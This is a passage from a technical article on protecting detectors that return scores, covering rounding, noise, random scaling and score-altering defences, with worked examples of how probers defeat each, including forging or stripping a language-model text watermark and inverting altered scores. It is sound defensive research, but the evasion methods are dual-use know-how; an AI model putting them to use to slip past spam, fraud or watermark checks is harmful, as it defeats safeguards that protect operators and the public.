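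Fewer bands are safer, but even two bands leak. Two bands amount to a yes-or-no verdict, and Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, still recovered face templates almost exactly for at least 97.6% of targets with that much feedback. A reasonable choice is one band for each action an honest recipient will take. If a site only allows, challenges or blocks, a fourth band is useful only to someone probing the detector.

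The position of the edges matters as much as their number. Rounding the toy scores to 0.1 puts edges at 0.65 and 0.75, with the blocking threshold of 0.70 between them. Comments scoring 0.668 and 0.731 both return 0.7, but the detector allows the first and blocks the second. A client who also sees the verdict can therefore split that band in two. The edges above 0.70 help a prober most, because the prober starts with a blocked input and crossing each edge confirms progress towards passing.

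If the client sees the verdict anyway, the designer can put one band edge exactly on the threshold and none above it. All blocked comments then return the same band, so someone revising a comment that scored 0.95 sees no change until it passes. An extra edge below the threshold, at 0.30, would do less harm than one above it, since it mainly helps people whose comments already pass and who want a safety margin in case the operator tightens the threshold later.

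The advice reverses when the client can't see the verdict, for example because the site quietly sends suspicious comments to moderation. A band edge at the threshold would then reveal the verdict, so the threshold should sit well inside a band.

Rounding the score into bands hides the differences within each band from honest users. Merchants can't tell which of the payments marked "high" to review first, and they can set their own thresholds only at the vendor's band edges. Two nearly identical photographs can also fall into different bands and seem to differ more than they do.

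Rounding also makes testing less precise. In its requirements for fingerprint software submitted for evaluation, NIST (2003) said that similarity scores "should not be quantized", so that it could analyse performance more accurately. A typical test produced 36 million comparisons, of which only 6,000 were true matches. To measure a very low false match rate, testers need to place a threshold precisely among the highest non-match scores, and coarse bands would lump many of those together.

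These losses mostly affect customers and testers, while the probing risk comes mostly from visitors. An operator can keep full scores on the server for customers and testers and send only bands to visitors, as long as a prober can't sign up as a customer.

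## Does adding noise to the score stop the leak?

Noise slows a prober down, and it does so more when it is large compared with the change in score the prober is trying to detect. It helps most when each edit moves the score only slightly and the operator's decision depends on much larger differences, but few detectors meet both conditions.

### Averaging out fresh noise

Suppose the toy detector adds fresh noise to every score it returns, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.05. A prober who repeats a query n times and averages the answers reduces the variance of the error from σ² to σ²/n. To compare two inputs, the prober averages n answers for each, and the difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a true difference Δ to stand out by two standard errors, the prober needs

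n = 8σ²/Δ²

repeats of each input. With σ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.01, that is 200 repeats of each, or 400 queries for one comparison. The prober then ranks the two inputs correctly about 98% of the time. Fifty repeats of each give 84%, which may be enough for a hill climber, who can recover from an occasional wrong step.

The number of repeated queries needed to detect an edit through the noise falls with the square of the change in score, so noise that hides an edit with a small effect does little to hide one with a large effect. The table shows three changes to the comment (2, 1, 0), whose true score is 0.818.

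| Change | Fall in true score | Correct ranking from one query each | Repeats of each for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition lowered from 1 to 0.9 | 0.008 | 54% | about 350 |
| Repetition removed | 0.087 | 89% | 3 |
| One link removed | 0.195 | 99.7% | 1 |

Noise also increases the number of queries needed to solve for the weights. If the prober sends once each the four inputs used earlier to recover the toy detector's weights, the estimated weight for links has a standard error of about 0.32, compared with a true value of 1.0. Repeating each input 100 times cuts the error to about 0.03 but takes 400 queries instead of four.

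### Beating the noise with larger changes

A prober can also overcome noise without repeating queries by making the signal larger. Suppose the operator returns log-odds instead of a probability and adds an error of at most 0.25. The prober submits a blank comment, with true log-odds of −1, and a comment with 100 links, with true log-odds of 99. Even with the worst possible errors, dividing the difference by 100 gives a weight per link between 0.995 and 1.005. A score capped at 1 prevents this, because the comment with 100 links returns 1.

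Many machine-learning competitions score predictions by *log-loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a competitor gave to the correct answer. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a competitor can choose predictions so that a single noisy score reveals several hidden answers exactly.

Take three hidden yes-or-no answers and a score with an error of up to 0.1 either way. The competitor predicts "yes" with log-odds of 0.9, 1.8 and 3.6, each double the last. These correspond to probabilities of 0.711, 0.858 and 0.973. Each true "yes" lowers the log-loss by a third of its log-odds, or 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. The eight possible sets of answers therefore produce eight different scores, spaced 0.3 apart:

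log-loss = 2.274 − 0.3k

Here k is a whole number from 0 to 7 whose binary digits are the hidden answers. If the organiser returns 0.85, the competitor calculates k = 4.75 and rounds to 5. Since 5 = 1 + 4, the first and third answers are "yes" and the second is "no". An error of 0.1 is too small to make the competitor round to the wrong k.

The competitor handles a larger error bound by spreading the predictions further apart. With unlimited arithmetic precision, they could recover any number of labels from one query at any bounded noise level, but the predictions needed soon come too close to 0 or 1 for a computer to represent. In simulations on an ordinary machine, Aggarwal and colleagues recovered 12 labels from one score when the noise was 0.01, 8 when it was 0.1, and 6 when it was 1, about as large as the score itself. With several queries, they recovered every label at all three noise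 levels.

This works because log-loss has no upper limit and the competitor controls how far apart the possible scores lie. Noise that grows with the score is harder to overcome. When the error is a percentage of the log-loss, the method still works for errors of up to 12.5%, but the same construction fails at 25%.

### Fixed noise

An operator can stop a prober from averaging out the noise over repeated queries by using fixed noise, which the detector computes from the input and a secret key. The same input then always gets the same noise, so the prober learns nothing new by repeating it.

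With fixed noise, a slightly different comment still gets a new error. If the prober varies x1 by up to 0.01 either way, the toy detector's true score moves by at most 0.0015, but each variant gets its own draw of the noise. Averaging the scores of 200 such variants works about as well as averaging 200 repeats under fresh noise. In an email, an extra space or a different greeting might also change the noise while barely moving the true score. Fixed noise protects more when inputs have few harmless variations, as with a card payment whose fields all mean something.

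The operator could compute the noise from a simplified version of the input, so that near-identical comments get the same noise. But the prober can then subtract one comment's score from another's, which cancels the noise and leaves the exact difference. However the operator simplifies the input, a small edit either gets new noise, which the prober can average out, or keeps the old noise, which the prober can subtract.

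El Choubassi and Moulin, in *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, point out that a prober prefers random errors to fixed ones because averaging reduces random errors. In their model of watermark probing, the prober starts each search for the boundary from a random point so that the measurement errors differ from one search to the next.

### Noise that follows the clock

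Hailey Buckingham and David Beveridge patented another kind of noise for malware detectors in 2023. Patent Leaderboard's *Hailey Buckingham* lists the patent under the security company Cylance. In *Machine learning model score obfuscation using time-based score oscillations* (2023), the detector adds a wave to its score, such as

noise(t) = A·sin(Bt) + C·cos(Dt)

where t is the time of the query and the operator picks A, B, C and D. The idea is that someone editing a malicious file will see the score move and credit their latest edit, when only the time has changed. Holding the noise steady for a while and then letting it jump might mislead them further. Customers who need the true score get the formula and the time, and subtract the noise.

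The patent reports no test results, and the design appears to have a weakness. If the noise depends only on the time, a prober can submit the original file and the edited one at the same moment and subtract one score from the other to cancel the noise. Suppose the wave adds 0.06 to the toy scores at that moment. The comment scores 0.878 with repetition and 0.791 without it, so the difference is still 0.087. This takes two queries per edit and needs no averaging.

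The patent also describes a version in which the noise shrinks as the true score approaches the threshold, so that the noisy score never falls on the wrong side. This makes the returned score most accurate near the threshold, where accuracy most helps a prober trying to cross it.

### Noise on the input

The operator can instead add noise to the input before the detector sees it. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh random noise to every pixel of a submitted photograph and return the classifier's scores for the noisy version. They found that the ratio ν/μ governs the effect, where ν is the size of the defender's noise and μ is the size of the prober's test steps. For a prober who estimates gradients, their bound on the number of queries grows in proportion to

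(ν/μ + 0.71)²

Noise as large as the prober's steps raises this bound about sixfold compared with no noise, and noise twice as large raises it about fifteenfold. But this is an upper bound on the number of queries the prober needs, so it does not guarantee the operator that the prober will need that many.

The prober can respond to the noise by taking larger steps. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that even small input noise neutralises most query-based attacks. Qin and colleagues argue that such results overestimate the defence because they ignore this response. In their tests, one gradient-estimation attack almost never failed once its steps were as large as the noise. But larger steps measure the slope less accurately. On large photographs, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the same attack's failure rate rose from 5% to 23% when the step size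 increased from 0.01 to 0.05.

Averaging repeated queries recovers the true score if the noise is on the returned score, but if the noise is on the input, it gives the mean score over a neighbourhood of similar inputs. The theory of Qin and colleagues therefore includes an error term that repeating the query can't remove. Averaging can still help the prober work out which way to change the input. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs, Square Attack succeeded 70% of the time with one query per step, 84% when it averaged five and 88% when it averaged ten, all within 10,000 queries. Averaging left fewer steps, but the steps were better by more than enough to make up for it. Two gradient-estimation attacks on larger photographs did slightly worse with averaging, because they ran out of queries.

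The noise lowers accuracy because it is added before the detector decides. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5 on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale, lowered one classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.6% to 93.6%. Square Attack still succeeded 88% of the time when attackers tuned their step size and number of repeats. Qin and colleagues then retrained the classifier briefly on noisy images so that it could tolerate noise of 0.05. Its accuracy was 92.4%, and the attack's success rate fell to 62%. For a classifier already trained on attacked images, adding the larger noise reduced the success rate from about half to 27%, at an accuracy of 87.4%.

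### Random scaling

Noise that never changes the verdict would avoid the loss of accuracy. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all of a classifier's *logits*, the raw scores it computes before converting them to probabilities, by a random positive number m, drawn anew for each query. Because m is positive and the same for every label, the top label stays on top.

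In the toy detector, this method multiplies the log-odds by a random factor m. If m lies between 0.5 and 10, the comment with log-odds of 1.5 can return any score from 0.679 to almost 1. Removing the repetition lowers the log-odds to 1.0, but a client who queries each version once ranks the two correctly only 68% of the time. Because a score of 0.679 is below the threshold of 0.70, the operator must decide the verdict from the unscaled score.

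Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square Attack against a CIFAR-10 classifier with noise added in four places. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the loss of accuracy and the attack success rate when the prober used a single answer to each query and when they averaged several.

| Where the randomness enters | Accuracy lost (points) | Single answers | Average of 10 | Average of 100 |
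|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3.4 | 57% | 74% | 85% |
| An inner layer of the network | 0.6 | 59% | 72% | 84% |
| The output logits | 0.4 | 57% | 70% | 84% |
| Scale, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 40% | 55% | 74% |
| Scale, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 36% | 43% | 73% |

The last column comes from a different sample of images, so small differences between it and the others mean little. Random scaling was the best defence throughout and did not reduce accuracy. But its success against single answers overstates the protection, because a prober who averaged 100 repeats got through nearly three quarters of the time. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that enough repeats can remove the randomness. They also note that scaling does little against a prober who uses only the verdict, because it leaves the verdict unchanged.

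A better-informed prober might not need to average. If the detector returns logits for three or more labels, the prober can divide the gap between the top two logits by the gap between the first and third. The random factor m appears in both gaps and cancels, so one query gives an exact ratio that falls to zero as the top two logits approach equality. Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging but not this method.

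If a detector returns only one risk score, a prober cannot take such a ratio. However, a prober who knows the range of m can use the highest of many answers instead of the average. After 100 repeats, the largest m is typically within about 1% of its upper limit, while the average is uncertain by about 5%. This holds whether m ranges up to 10 or 1,000, provided the detector returns enough decimal places to recover the log-odds.

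With fewer decimals, the wide range protects the score mainly by removing most of its information. For the comment with log-odds of 1.5, over 99% of the draws between 0.5 and 1,000 give a score that rounds to 1.000. The client then gets little more than a verdict, which the operator could have returned without a score.

The narrower range also harms honest users of the score. On average, it changed the classifier's probabilities less than the other kinds of noise did, but some changes were large, and *calibration error*, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.0%. It also makes rankings less reliable. The scaled scores put two toy comments with true scores of 0.818 and 0.953 in the wrong order 22% of the time.

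### Random verdicts near the threshold

None of these methods stops a prober from bisecting on the verdict unless the verdict is noisy too. Watermark researchers tried making the verdict noisy in the 1990s, in response to the sensitivity attack. In *Device for optically scanning a record carrier*, a Philips patent filed in 1998, Linnartz, Maes and colleagues describe a detector with two thresholds. The detector always reports a watermark above the higher threshold, never reports one below the lower threshold, and answers at random in between.

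If the detector flips a fair coin throughout the zone between the two thresholds, a pirate who gradually degrades an image will soon see a "no watermark" answer and know roughly where the zone begins. They therefore made the probability of reporting a watermark rise smoothly from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the higher one. A pirate can still submit one image 100 times, count 90 reports of a watermark, and work out where in the zone the image lies. To prevent this, they fixed the noise for each image, so that the same image always gets the same answer.

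How well the method works depends on how the detector computes that noise. One suggestion in the patent is to compute it from the sum of all pixel values. A pirate who raises one pixel and lowers another by the same amount leaves the sum, and therefore the noise, unchanged, and so faces an ordinary sharp threshold again. The patent's other suggestion, to compute the noise from the detector's score, avoids this particular problem.

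Linnartz and colleagues claim that their detector increases a pirate's work "by several orders of magnitude", but they give no data. In Mansour and Tewfik's analysis, by contrast, the number of tests still grows linearly with the size of the image.

Random verdicts also mean that a blocked input can pass if it is resubmitted. Suppose the toy detector adds fresh noise with σ = 0.05 before comparing the score with 0.70. The comment that scores 0.731 gets through 27% of the time, so its author needs about four attempts on average. An honest comment scoring 0.668 gets blocked 26% of the time. Fixing the noise for each input stops plain retries, but a spammer can submit slightly different versions until the noise brings one below the threshold, and that version will pass every time. Placing the random zone entirely on the allowed side, as the patent does, prevents inputs above the original threshold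 from passing by chance but blocks more honest inputs.

### Secret random subsets

*Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking* (Venkatesan and Jakubowski, Microsoft, 2005) randomises the calculation of the watermark score instead. The detector picks many secret random subsets of the numbers that carry the watermark, computes a score from each subset, and returns the median. The experiments used 500 subsets, each containing 1.25% of the numbers.

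This design is meant to defeat a prober who guesses part of the watermark. The prober builds an artificial image in which k of the numbers are very large and tries all 2^k combinations of plus and minus signs for them. When a detector scores the whole image at once, the correct combination gives a strong response, so the prober can work out the watermark two or three numbers at a time.

Extreme values have little effect on the median as long as they affect fewer than half of the subsets. With 10 altered numbers, only about 12% of the subsets contain an altered number. The median stayed near zero even when all 10 guesses were right, while the average indicated a watermark. With 32 altered numbers, about a third of the subsets contain at least one, and the median came close to the threshold. Complete success took 64 to 128 correct guesses. Such guessing is impractical because even 32 signs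 have about 4.3 billion combinations.

That is a much larger gain than adding noise to the final score gives, because the prober can't get useful feedback from a small part of the image. But the tests of the median covered only this guessing method, not a prober who starts near the threshold and combines many small changes, as in the sensitivity attack.

Randomised detection also makes the detector less accurate. *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness* describes this loss of accuracy in general terms, and El Choubassi and Moulin quantify a related loss. They consider a detector that deliberately uses a slightly wrong statistical model of images, a technique they had also used to build randomised detectors. The wrong model reduces the information a prober gets from each measurement.

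In the paper's example, the best model for detection has an *error exponent* of 0.00699, so the chance of a mistake is at most e^(−0.00699n) for a watermark spread over n numbers. Lowering the exponent by less than 1% forced a prober to take 2.6 times as many measurements for the same accuracy, and lowering it by 6% forced 7.7 times as many. For n = 1,000, the 6% reduction raises the upper limit on the error rate from 0.09% to 0.14%. This trade-off favors the operator, but it only multiplies the prober's work by a constant, and the figures come from a mathematical model of images.

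### Differentially private scores

*Differential privacy* gives a formal way to choose how much noise to add. It is usually used to publish statistics about a group without revealing whether any one person's record is in the data. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues) suggests it as a defence against label inference. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a public detector for watermarked text.

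A text watermark makes a language model favour words from a secret list. The detector checks how often those words appear and gives higher scores to text that looks watermarked. If the public can see the score, a forger can write a sentence, try several alternatives for each word, and keep those that raise the score. The finished text then carries a company's watermark even though the company's model didn't write it. Someone who wants to remove a watermark can instead keep the alternatives that lower the score.

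To hide the effect of any single word, the operator treats two texts that differ in one word as neighbours. A detector is differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours A and B and every set S of possible answers,

P(answer to A is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(answer to B is in S) + δ

The parameters ε and δ set the strength of the guarantee. With ε = 0.1 and δ close to zero, no answer is more than about 11% more likely for one text than for its neighbour, so a single answer gives very little information about which word was better. To achieve this, the operator adds Gaussian noise that is much larger than the biggest change one word can make to the score.

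Pang (2024), in an article about the work, reports that the noise lowered detection accuracy from 98.2% to 97.2% for one watermark, while the success rate of forgeries fell to 0%.

The guarantee weakens as the prober sends more queries. Under the simplest rule for combining answers, their ε values add up, so 100 answers with ε = 0.1 each give a total of 10, which guarantees almost nothing. The guarantee also weakens when the prober changes many words at once, and Pang acknowledges that larger changes can still give a prober useful information. The zero success rate applies to the forgery method tested.

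Noise protects less well against removing a watermark than against forging one. If the noise hides which words carry the watermark, the prober chooses replacements almost at random. Random replacements don't help a forger, who needs an unusually large number of words from the secret list, but they still help someone trying to remove the watermark by making those words less common.

Forgery detection loses so little accuracy because a text watermark builds up over many words. In one of Pang's examples, a passage scored 5.98 with the watermark and 0.16 without it, against a threshold of 4. Noise can therefore be large compared with the effect of one word but small compared with the gap between watermarked and unwatermarked text. The toy detector has no such gap. Removing one link lowers its score by 0.195. To make a prober submit each version 100 times to see that change, the noise would need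 a standard deviation of about 0.7, on a score that only runs from 0 to 1.

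## Can the returned score be altered to mislead a prober?

An operator can leave every verdict unchanged and alter the scores so that a prober's progress looks like failure. This works well against a prober who trusts the scores, but one who knows the rule for altering them can often get around it. Honest users also receive the misleading scores.

### Reversing the slope

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a design of this kind, called AAA. It alters a classifier's *margin*, the highest logit minus the second highest. A prober tries to lower the margin because the label changes when it reaches zero. The toy detector's equivalent is the distance between a blocked comment's log-odds and the threshold of 0.847. For the comment (2, 1, 0), that distance is 0.653.

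AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the slope inside each one:

c = (⌊L/τ⌋ + 1/2)·τ

reported margin = c − α·(L − c)

Here L is the true margin, the brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down to a whole number, c is the middle of the interval, and α sets how steep the reversed slope is. If α is 1, a margin near the top of its interval is reported near the bottom, and vice versa. The reported margin stays within its interval, so it never crosses zero and the verdict stays the same.

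Suppose the toy detector uses τ = 1 and α = 1. The comment's margin of 0.653 becomes 0.347, so the detector returns a score of 0.768 instead of 0.818. Removing the repetition lowers the true margin to 0.153 but raises the reported margin to 0.847. The returned score rises to 0.845 while the true score falls to 0.731, so a hill climber puts the repetition back. But the rule can't hide an edit that crosses the threshold. Removing one link from the original comment still gets it past the detector.

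Chen and colleagues tested AAA on CIFAR-10 photographs, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 8 out of 255. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack, an undefended classifier labelled 0.09% of the images correctly. With AAA it labelled 80.6% correctly, compared with about 95% before the attack. QueryNet, an attack that trains surrogates, reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 49.6%.

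The obvious response is to do the opposite of what the score suggests and keep the changes that raise it. With 100 queries, this cut accuracy under AAA from 81.4% to 57.3%. Chen and colleagues therefore offered a second version, which replaces the straight reversed slope with a wave:

reported margin = L − α·τ·sin(2π(L − c)/τ)

The wave moves with the true score in some parts of each interval and against it in others, so neither following the returned score nor opposing it works throughout. Accuracy stayed at 76.4% when the prober opposed the score, again with 100 queries. Chen and colleagues also argued that real probers would not know the rule and would need many queries and much effort to discover it.

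A hundred queries were too few for a fair test. Dashtbani and colleagues tested a prober that follows the score down until ten attempts in a row bring no progress, then follows it up until that stalls too, and keeps alternating. With up to 10,000 queries per image, alternating raised the attack success rate against the wave version from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, compared with 115 for those that simply followed the score.

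### Two interleaved branches

AAA is vulnerable because each stretch of its curve slopes consistently one way, and a prober can find out which. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, break the curve into pieces too short to follow. Their rule measures how far the true margin L lies above the bottom of its interval, then reports a value on one of two branches:

b = ⌊L/τ⌋·τ and r = L − b

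upper branch: b + hτ + (1 − h)·r

lower branch: b + hτ − h·r

The number h, between 0 and 1, sets the height at which the branches meet. The rule divides each interval into narrow strips and alternates between the upper and lower branches from strip to strip. Real progress lowers the reported margin on the upper branch, as it should, but raises it on the lower branch.

The table shows both rules applied to the toy comment as its author reduces the repetition x2. The interval length is 1, h is 0.3, and each strip covers 2% of the interval.

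| x2 | True margin | AAA, straight slope | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.653 | 0.347 | 0.757 (upper) |
| 0.95 | 0.628 | 0.372 | 0.112 (lower) |
| 0.9 | 0.603 | 0.397 | 0.722 (upper) |
| 0 | 0.153 | 0.847 | 0.254 (lower) |

Under the Dashed Line Defense, a hill climber accepts the first small reduction because the reported margin drops from 0.757 to 0.112. After that, every further reduction within the interval looks worse. Switching direction helps only briefly, because the prober would then accept the reading of 0.722, which is on the upper branch, where following the score upwards leads away from the threshold.

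Fu and colleagues prove a limit for a version that picks the branch at random, choosing the upper one with probability p. Suppose an image starts at least one full interval from the boundary and each edit changes the true margin by less than ε. A plain hill climber then succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

even with unlimited queries. With τ = 6, ε = 0.5 and p = 0.5, that is one chance in 2,048. In their experiments, however, plain hill climbing beat this version on 30% of images with one classifier. Many images must therefore start closer to the boundary than the theorem requires, or single edits must move the margin much further.

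They advise against deploying the random version, because a prober can resubmit an input until both branches have appeared and then always use the higher reading. If the branches are equally likely, seeing both takes three queries on average, fewer than the five that Fu and colleagues calculate. The version they recommend always returns the same answer for the same input.

### Four tactics against each defence

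Fu and colleagues compared the defences on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels. They used one photograph per label, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. The prober had 2,500 queries per image and could change each pixel value by about 13 out of 255. All four tactics were variants of Square Attack:

- Plain hill climbing keeps only changes that lower the reported margin.
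- The reversing tactic switches direction after 23 attempts without progress.
- The exploring tactic also accepts half of the changes that look worse.
- *Simulated annealing* accepts changes that look worse with a probability that depends on how much worse they look and shrinks over time.

The table shows the share of images that one of the three classifiers, a WideResNet, still labelled correctly.

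| Tactic | No defence | AAA, straight slope | AAA, wave | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hill climbing | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reversing | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Exploring | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The reversing tactic cuts the accuracy of AAA's straight slope to 22.2%, although the slope looks like the best defence against plain hill climbing. Random noise on the input kept 53.1% in its worst case, and the Dashed Line Defense never fell below 60.9%. On the other two classifiers, AAA's straight slope fell to 17.5% and 40.6% in its worst cases, while the Dashed Line Defense kept 66.3% and 81.4%.

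The 60.9% figure is hard to interpret because simulated annealing was the most successful tactic against the Dashed Line Defense but a poor one in general, leaving even the undefended classifier at 58.1%. The new defence may have resisted the four tactics partly because none was well suited to attacking it.

A prober who knows τ and h has a better tactic, which is to invert the formula. Within an interval, every upper-branch reading is at least hτ above the bottom and every lower-branch reading is below that height, so the prober can tell which branch a reading came from and solve for the true margin. In the toy example, a reading of 0.112 is below 0.3, so r is (0.3 − 0.112)/0.3, or 0.627. A reading of 0.722 is above 0.3, so r is (0.722 − 0.3)/0.7, or 0.603. Both match the true margins in the table to within rounding. The prober can then hill climb using these margins as if the defence weren't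 there.

Fu and colleagues did not test whether a prober could undo the alteration. Keeping τ and h secret would make this harder, but a prober who varied one feature in small steps and plotted the returned scores could probably see both branches and estimate both values. AAA's straight slope is even easier to undo. If α is 1, applying the same rule a second time gives back the true margin.

### Choosing the most misleading answer

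The Gradient Confusion Defense of Javeri and colleagues has no fixed curve to undo. For each input, it looks for the list of probabilities that would mislead a prober most, within a limit on how far the list may differ from the true one:

minimise ∇f · ∇g, subject to Σ|yₖ − ŷₖ| ≤ ξ

Here ŷ is the true list of probabilities and y is the reported one. The function f is the top probability minus the runner-up in the true list, and g is the same gap in the reported list. The symbol ∇ means the gradient. The dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and sums the results, and the sum is negative when the gradients point in broadly opposite directions. The limit ξ was 0.5 in the experiments.

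Solving this exactly is circular, because the gradient of g depends on the scores the defence would return for neighbouring inputs. Javeri and colleagues approximate that gradient using the classifier's *Jacobian*, a table of how much each logit changes with each input number. They use it to calculate the most misleading direction, then search for the permitted probabilities that come closest to producing that direction. If the search changes the top label, a final step restores it.

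They also show that when a hill climber takes very small steps in random directions, its chance of misjudging a step is the angle between the true and reported gradients divided by 180 degrees. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed at around 25 to 28 degrees, so about 15% of comparisons would come out wrong. AAA's wave version settled at 8 to 10 degrees, or about 5%. Most comparisons are therefore still right under both defences, but Javeri and colleagues argue that the errors add up over many steps, and repeating a query doesn't correct them because the answer is always the same.

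With up to 1,000 queries per image and a limit on the change to each pixel, Square Attack succeeded on 99.4% of CIFAR-10 images without a defence, 43.4% with AAA's wave and 30.7% with Gradient Confusion. With a limit on the total size of the change instead, the success rates were 87.8%, 9.8% and 4.2%. Gradient Confusion did worse than AAA under the per-pixel limit on ImageNet with a vision transformer, a different type of network. Square Attack succeeded there on 33.8% of images against Gradient Confusion and 26.7% against AAA.

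Javeri and colleagues then tested Gradient Confusion on the vision transformer against two adaptive probers. One averaged ten answers to each query and succeeded on 24.0% of images. The other alternated direction, as in the test by Dashtbani and colleagues, and succeeded on 30.1%. In the same test, the highest success rate was 40.5% against AAA and 36.2% against random scaling, so Javeri and colleagues conclude that Gradient Confusion is the most robust of the three.

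But neither adaptive prober beat the 33.8% that plain Square Attack had achieved on the same classifier, though this comparison assumes the adaptive tests used the same per-pixel limit, which the paper doesn't specify. Averaging was bound to do badly, because Gradient Confusion returns the same answer each time an input is repeated. These tests show that two methods built for other defences don't work well on this one, but they are little evidence of how it would hold up against a prober who sets out to beat it.

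### Testing against a prober who knows the defence

A defence is practically untested until it has been tried against probers who know about it. AAA lost most of its protection when probers switched to a tactic that takes a few lines of code.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found the same problem more widely. They re-examined nine defences that do extra computation on each input, and all nine were less robust than reported. In the most extreme case, a better attack reduced accuracy under attack from the reported 51% to 3.7%. Four of the nine weakened the underlying classifier. Most of these attacks had full access to the classifier, which a prober who sees only returned scores does not have.

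One defence adjusted each input to make the classifier more confident in the label it had already chosen, which flattens the scores a prober tries to follow. Its designers reported 79.2% accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues attacked it using only the returned labels, with 10,000 queries per image, and accuracy fell to 66.6%, the same as the undefended classifier's accuracy under attack.

The same test would expose AAA, the Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion, because all three leave the verdict unchanged. Chen and colleagues accept this but consider verdict-based attacks too slow to matter much. In their tests, 2,500 queries of one such attack left an undefended classifier at 94.1% accuracy when only moderate changes to the image were allowed, but at 10.4% when larger ones were. The attack's success therefore depended on how much the prober could change the image, and altering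 the scores would not have reduced it.

Croce and colleagues recommend tailoring attacks to each defence and checking that they beat the standard ones. If the tailored attacks do worse, as with Gradient Confusion, the tester has probably not found the right attack. A designer who alters the score should at least give the tester the formula and its constants, allow thousands of queries, and include an attack that ignores the score.

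### What honest users receive

An altered score misleads everyone who reads it. The toy version of AAA returns 0.845 for the comment whose true score is 0.731, and 0.768 for the one whose true score is 0.818. A moderator who sorts blocked comments by score would open these two in the wrong order. The rule preserves verdicts only at the operator's threshold, so a customer who sets their own threshold at 0.80 would block the first comment and allow the second, when the true scores call for the opposite.

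The experiments used an interval length of 6, which allows much larger distortions. On a detector with two labels and a threshold of 0.5, AAA's straight slope would turn a true score of 0.60 into 0.996 and a true score of 0.99 into 0.80.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that AAA improves calibration. Their full method looks for logits that come close to both the misleading margin and a corrected confidence:

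minimise |margin − target margin| + β·|top probability − calibrated probability|

The weight β balances the two aims. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error fell from 3.5% to 2.5%, and Dashtbani and colleagues measured a small improvement with the wave version. Some of the improvement probably comes from the correction, a standard technique that an operator can apply without AAA. Calibration error is an average over many inputs, so it can improve even if the scores rank individual inputs in the wrong order.

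Gradient Confusion distorts the output more than AAA or random scaling does. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the differences between true and reported probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.33 for random scaling. That is above the limit of 0.5, probably because the method rescales the probabilities and restores the top label after the search. Dashtbani and colleagues say that distorted confidence can harm uses such as medical decisions, which should rest on high-confidence outputs.

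AAA and the Dashed Line Defense need only the classifier's output, so a business could add them to a detector it bought. Gradient Confusion needs the Jacobian, which requires access to the model's internals, and it makes each prediction take about 15% longer.

Altering the score also raises a question of honesty if the operator describes it as a probability, because customers then receive a number the operator knows is wrong. The operator could tell trusted customers how it alters the score so that they can undo the change, but a prober who signs up as a customer would learn this too.

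### From image labels to spam and fraud scores

The experiments on all three designs used photo classifiers with 10 or 1,000 labels. A spam or fraud detector usually has two, which leaves these methods much less freedom to alter the scores. With ten labels, AAA can set the margin between the top two and still adjust the top probability by moving probability to or from the other eight. With two labels, the margin determines the probability, so the score can't be calibrated if the margin is misleading.

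Gradient Confusion loses even more of its effect with two labels, because its formula then always gives the reported gap a gradient in the same direction as the true gap's. The defence can only make that gradient look flatter by exaggerating the detector's confidence. Under a limit of 0.5, it could raise scores that are already above 0.5 by at most 0.25. Scores of 0.75 and above would all come back as 1, while lower ones would keep their order and still guide a hill climber. *The best defense is a good offense* (2017), an earlier proposal to return slightly wrong probabilities to mislead people who copy models, left the two-label case to future work.

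The alteration is also easier to undo when a detector has few features. On the toy detector, AAA's straight slope reverses the effect of each feature but keeps its size. A prober who makes small changes within one interval and converts the scores to log-odds gets weights of −1.0, −0.5 and 0.8, which are the true weights with their signs flipped. If the prober knows that links make a comment more suspicious, they can restore the correct signs.

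Altering scores, like rounding them, works less well against a spammer who can delete a link or rewrite a sentence than against someone who can make only faint edits to a photograph.

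## Can repeated probing be limited or noticed?

A limit on queries protects a detector only if a prober needs many more answers than an honest client does. An operator can also look for signs of probing in past queries. The newest systems catch nearly all the standard attacks on image classifiers, but some still confuse probers with honest clients who submit many versions of the same thing.

### How many queries to allow

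A client can learn at most the number of answers it receives times the maximum information in each answer. A verdict carries at most one bit, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits. An operator who returns verdicts instead of scores can therefore allow nearly seven times as many queries without raising the limit on what a client can learn.

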